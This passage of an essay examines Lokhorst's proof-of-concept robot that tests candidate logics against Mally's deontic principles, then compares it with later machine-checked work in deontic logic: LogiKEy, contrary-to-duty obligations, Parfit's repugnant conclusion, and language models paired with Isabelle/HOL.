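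But a person wouldn't need a hundred lines. The encyclopedia entry on Mally derives T1 in six steps and T2 in four. It presents these derivations as classical, but every step is also valid in Łukasiewicz's logic. They are much shorter because they use familiar laws, such as the one that lets you swap A and B in "if A, then if B, then C". Prover9 had only the axioms and had to derive such laws itself. So the hundred lines are a better reason to give the program a few useful lemmas than to keep people from working on the problem.

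Refuting T3 in intuitionistic logic took some human ingenuity, as Lokhorst acknowledges, although MaGIC was useful. The refutation in the encyclopedia's notes uses a small table of truth values that the logician J. C. C. McKinsey published in 1939. Lokhorst found the remaining cases relatively easy for both computers and people. Little in this test therefore required a computer, although one is welcome help because answering 28 questions by hand is tedious.

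The case for reliability is better. A person or another program can check a Prover9 derivation line by line, and a countermodel is just as easy to check once found. Reasoning about duty in English is rarely so easy to check. But the programs can only work with what people give them, and the paper contains a small error of this kind. The ninth axiom in its list for intuitionistic logic is A → (~A → A), which already follows from the first. It should be A → (~A → B), which says that a sentence and its negation together imply anything. Without that axiom, the list defines a weaker system called minimal logic, which Lokhorst says he does not study separately. The error happens to be harmless here, since minimal logic gives the same four results as H. A theorem prover would not have detected it, because the wrong axiom creates no inconsistency.

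Lokhorst rightly calls his design a "proof of concept". The programs ran on formulas, with no physical robot, and the test did not use KR to draw any practical conclusions. The design also doesn't specify what the robot should do if no logic passes, or if several do, since Meta can't rank them. Neither case arose with these seven candidates, because only KR passed. If Lokhorst had left out KR, the robot would have rejected every logic it had, and it would have had nothing left to change, because Mally's principles and the tests were both fixed.

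## Whether choosing a logic is meta-ethics

Several readers who discussed Lokhorst's paper on an internet forum in 2011 were unimpressed. One thought Lokhorst had mechanised meta-logic rather than meta-ethics. Another found no meta-ethical claim in the paper except the four tests, which seemed obvious to this reader, and complained that Lokhorst moved the word "obligatory" around without explaining what obligation is.

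In the philosophers' sense of "meta-ethics", these readers were right. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, describe what meta-ethics offers people who want to build a machine that makes moral judgements. The builders first have to decide whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, the machine might detect them. If there aren't, it can only simulate how people judge. The builders must also decide whether a moral judgement is a belief or something closer to a desire. If a machine classifies stealing as wrong but has no motivation to avoid it, philosophers disagree about whether it has made a moral judgement at all.

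Lokhorst's design leaves all this open, with the partial exception of T2, OA → A, which has an obligation in its if-clause. If "the nurse ought to shut the cabinet" merely expresses a feeling, it is hard to see what "if the nurse ought to shut the cabinet" means, because someone who utters the conditional need not have the feeling. This difficulty, known as the Frege-Geach problem, does not arise for cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements are beliefs. Frank and Klincewicz recommend cognitivism to engineers as the less demanding option, though they grant that a position can be easy to implement and still be wrong. Lokhorst assumes that obligations can stand in if-clauses, and the robot cannot question this assumption.

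The reader who spoke of meta-logic also made the best point in Lokhorst's defence: the procedure looks a lot like an old way of doing ethics. Philosophers often test a theory against moral judgements they are sure of. If a theory implies that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five others, many reject it, however attractive its principles are. T1 works the same way. Frank and Klincewicz point out that even a moral microscope's answers would need checking against other values, principles and cases.

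But the likeness is only partial, because in reflective equilibrium, the method that van den Hoven favours, people may also revise their principles or their judgments about the cases. The robot can do neither, so it carries out one step of the method and people do the rest.

### Who chose the tests

People also chose the tests, and with different tests the robot would choose a different logic. Lokhorst himself gives the example of a test for is-ought fallacies, which he defines as formulas of the form A → OB or A → ~OB in which A and B contain neither O nor u. If such a formula is derivable, a plain fact implies by logic alone that somebody has a duty, or that nobody has. Philosophers have argued since David Hume about whether facts can imply duties, so this test would bring the robot closer to meta-ethics in the ordinary sense.

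According to Lokhorst, R is the only one of the seven logics that avoids is-ought fallacies when combined with Mally's principles. Strict implication, Łukasiewicz's logic and intuitionistic logic fail because T1 has the forbidden form. KR fails because of its extra axiom, (A & ~A) → B. Substituting OB for B gives (A & ~A) → OB, so it is a theorem, for example, that if the cabinet is both open and not open, the nurse ought to burn down the hospital. KR needed this axiom to pass test D, so adding the new test changes the choice from KR to R. If the robot applied all five tests, it would reject every logic it has, since R fails D.

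A robot's information about the cabinet can easily be contradictory, for example if two sensors disagree, even though no cabinet is ever both open and not open. A robot that reasoned with KR could then derive that it ought to do anything at all. With R it could not, but R allows two duties to conflict. Some deontic logicians want to allow this because they think people sometimes face real moral conflicts. If they removed D from the list, both R and KR would pass, and Meta could not choose between them.

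The verdict does depend on the tests, but every ethical enquiry starts from somebody's judgements. Writing these judgements as formulas shows what else a person must accept in order to keep each one. Here, people who want to exclude conflicts of duty have to accept that contradictory facts create duties, unless they change something else.

Lokhorst doubted that the robot could have shown that R passes, and he was probably right. A theorem prover can reject a logic by finding a single is-ought fallacy, but accepting one requires a proof that none of infinitely many formulas is derivable, and Meta examines formulas one at a time.

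### Principles that the robot cannot change

A more serious limitation is that Mally's principles are held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to repair them while keeping classical logic. The simpler one, by Stefania Centrone, takes two steps.

1. Replace principle 1 with a rule: if B → C is provable, then so is (A → OB) → (A → OC).
2. Drop principle 3.

Principle 1 extended an obligation to anything the obligatory thing happened to imply, so it made the open cabinet obligatory. The new rule extends obligations only to what follows by logic, and logic alone can't prove that the cabinet is open. The rule also avoids the problem with John, the sick thief. Logic alone can't prove that prison would kill him, because that is a fact about his illness, so it no longer follows that he ought to die.

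The result is standard deontic logic, KD, except that u stands for something trivially true. The other repair keeps principle 3 but treats "requires" as a basic notion instead of defining it as A → OB. It also yields KD, with u as a genuine duty. It agrees less well than the relevant version with Mally's sorting of his theorems, with twenty mismatches compared to twelve.

In KD, OA means that A is true in every acceptable world. A world is a complete way things might be, and there is always at least one acceptable world. Suppose the cabinet is in fact open, and there are two acceptable worlds. The cabinet is shut in both. In one, the visitor is on the ward with a mask, and in the other she stays away and wears none. We can now check the four tests against this example.

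- **T1** is not derivable. The cabinet is open, but it is not open in the acceptable worlds, so it isn't obligatory that it be open.
- **T2** is not derivable. The cabinet ought to be shut, and it isn't.
- **T3** is not derivable. In both acceptable worlds the visitor wears a mask or stays off the ward, but she doesn't wear a mask in both or stay away in both.
- **D** is derivable. If A is true in every acceptable world, then ~A is true in none of them, and since there is at least one, ~A is not obligatory.

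So KD passes, even though it uses the classical logic that made Mally's own system fail. The robot could never arrive at KD, because it cannot remove principles 1 and 3, which are not theorems of KD.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that for a machine to have its own ethics rather than its designers', it must be able to derive the moral principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise its moral framework when it detects an inconsistency. Lokhorst's robot comes closest to meeting the third requirement, but when its reasoning leads to an unacceptable result, it discards a logic rather than a moral principle.

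Lokhorst could answer that this is a limitation of his example. His method allows other deontic systems, and he lists them among the topics for further work. If the robot had a second deontic module containing the repaired principles, and a module for classical logic, Meta could test each set of principles with each base logic. At least two combinations would pass, KR with Mally's principles and classical logic with the repaired ones, so the robot would need a way to rank them. It would also still be choosing from a list drawn up by people, which is less than deriving principles in Lu's sense.

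### What four formulas miss

One forum reader had heard that innocent-looking deontic logics can prove murder obligatory, and doubted that the four tests would catch this. The doubt was justified, because KD passes all four and still has well-known paradoxes. A mild one is that every logical truth is obligatory, so it ought to be the case that the cabinet is either open or not.

The more damaging paradoxes concern contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when somebody has already broken another obligation. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, found one in European data protection law. Let L be "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and E "the company erases Peter's data". Slightly simplified, their premises are:

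- OL: the company ought to process the data lawfully.
- O(L → ~E): it ought to be that, if the company processes the data lawfully, it keeps them. (This comes from an agreement with the customer.)
- ~L → OE: if the company has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
- ~L: the company has processed the data unlawfully.

This is an ordinary situation of the kind the law is meant to deal with, but it has unacceptable consequences in KD.

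1. From OL and O(L → ~E) it follows that O~E. The company ought to keep the data.
2. From ~L and ~L → OE it follows that OE. The company ought to erase the data.
3. By D, these can't both be true, so the premises are contradictory.
4. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including that it is obligatory to kill Mary, another person in the example.

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL found the contradiction within a few milliseconds. The proof uses D, the one formula the robot requires. Writing the rule about erasure as O(~L → E) avoids the contradiction but makes the rule useless. It then follows from OL, whatever E stands for, and no longer requires the company to erase the data after it has broken the law.

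KR, the only logic that the robot accepts, would also lead it to conclude that killing Mary is obligatory. Mally's principle 3 turns O(L → ~E) into L → O~E. Together with OL, this gives O~E by one of Mally's theorems that holds even in R. The other premises give OE. D is derivable in KR, and KR's extra axiom then lets the robot derive the obligation to kill Mary from OE, O~E and D. In R, which the robot rejects, this derivation stops at the two conflicting duties, OE and O~E.

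In Lokhorst's defence, his four tests eliminated six logics, and they can be useful without detecting every flaw. He could add a fifth test for contrary-to-duty obligations, but it would have to be a different kind of test. The problem with these obligations only appears once someone adds particular rules and facts to the logic, and Lokhorst tested each logic with only Mally's general principles.

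### Changing the deontic logic too

Benzmüller and colleagues designed their framework, LogiKEy, for experiments with such cases. It has three layers, with deontic logics at the bottom, moral or legal theories in the middle and applications at the top. A user who finds a problem at a higher layer can change a lower one, including the deontic logic. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre explained in an earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, that logicians do not agree on the best deontic logic and that the best choice may depend on the application.

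The user defines each logic inside higher-order logic, a very expressive version of classical logic that can describe worlds and their properties. For KD, the user writes that OA is true at a world if A is true at every world acceptable from it. To get another deontic logic, the user changes the definition. Isabelle/HOL then divides the work as Meta does. Its Sledgehammer tool calls theorem provers, and its Nitpick tool looks for countermodels.

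For the data protection case, the three authors replaced KD with the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist's system E, which ranks worlds from better to worse. "Given A, B is obligatory" is true if B holds in all the best worlds among those where A holds. In the best worlds overall, the company processes Peter's data lawfully and keeps them. In the best of the worlds where it has already broken the law, it erases them. The two duties apply in different circumstances, so they don't conflict. Nitpick found a structure in which all the premises hold, and a countermodel to the claim that someone ought to kill Mary.

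Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that logicians already knew E can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, but they showed that a computer can carry out such reasoning in practice, at least in a small example. The countermodel generators failed on a logic of action and time that a student encoded, because that logic needs infinite structures and the generators search only finite ones.

In a larger test, David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for his Principle of Generic Consistency, an elaboration of the golden rule. The provers verified the main steps and helped find and fix some minor flaws. This supports the claim that the conclusion follows from the premises as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised them, but philosophers still have to decide whether to accept those premises.

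### Parfit's populations

In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) use system E both to reason about the logic and to assess arguments in ethics, and they distinguish the two uses. The forum reader drew much the same distinction in 2011.

For the first use, they examined how conditions on the ranking of worlds affect the logic. For example, if the ranking is transitive and any two worlds are comparable, then using a permission does not change one's other duties. The programs proved that such conditions are sufficient for the corresponding axioms, but not that they are necessary, and Nitpick found structures in which an axiom held without its condition. Isabelle/HOL checked the whole file in under two minutes on a computer with 8 GB of memory.

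The second use concerns the British philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parent and Benzmüller worked with a smaller version that compares three populations.

- **A:** everyone has a very good life.
- **A+:** the same number of people have equally good lives, and there are extra people whose lives are less good but worth living.
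- **B:** there are as many people as in A+, all equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A.

A+ seems at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living can't make things worse. B seems better than A+, because it has more welfare and more equality. Yet A seems better than B, and denying this leads to the repugnant conclusion if the argument is repeated. These three judgements are inconsistent if "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have therefore proposed giving up transitivity.

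Parent and Benzmüller found that one can weaken transitivity instead. One way is to forbid only circles in which each world is strictly better than the next. If A and A+ are equally good, A can be better than B and B better than A+ without forming such a circle. Using Nitpick, they confirmed that the three judgements are consistent under this condition. The judgements are also consistent if only "strictly better" has to be transitive, but only when several worlds can contain the same population. With one world for each population, A would be strictly better than A+. A third way of weakening transitivity, the interval order condition, still led to a contradiction.

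They also found that, on one definition of "best", even full transitivity leads to no contradiction if there are infinitely many worlds and some of them are incomparable. They used the provers to establish the contradiction for up to seven worlds, but had to prove by hand that it arises for any finite number. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether these results make the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive.

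This work goes well beyond what Lokhorst's robot can do, since it varies the deontic logic and applies it to a real dispute in ethics, but people decide what to vary. Neither Benzmüller and colleagues nor Parent and Benzmüller cite Lokhorst, so there is no sign that he influenced them.

### Language models and provers

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined two language models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, both old by then, with Isabelle/HOL and several of LogiKEy's logics. Each of their 103 test cases has a premise, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. In one case, a feverish and severely confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. The language model translates the text into formulas, and Isabelle/HOL tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the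 model revises the explanation, up to three times.

GPT-4o did best with KD, succeeding in 77.67% of cases, despite KD's trouble with broken duties. First-order logic, which has no special symbol for obligation, was better for everyday reasoning, while the deontic logics were better for ethical cases. Again, which logic does best depends heavily on the test.

Success here means only that the conclusion follows from the premise and the explanation, not that it is right. In the patient's case, the model working with KD tried to complete the argument by adding that you ought to give the treatment when its life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against it no longer applies, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The machine can supply a moral principle, which Lokhorst's robot cannot. But no part of the system checks whether the principle has unacceptable consequences,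 which was Meta's function. Farjami and colleagues suggest that future systems might select a logic to suit the task, an idea close to Lokhorst's.

By September 2026 an AI assistant could also help to write machine-checked proofs in philosophy, though this still took a good deal of human attention. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) examines Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God and checks every theorem in two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Lean 4. Its author developed much of the code with Anthropic's Claude, but had to correct one of the programs several times, including five times in response to an outside reader's reviews.
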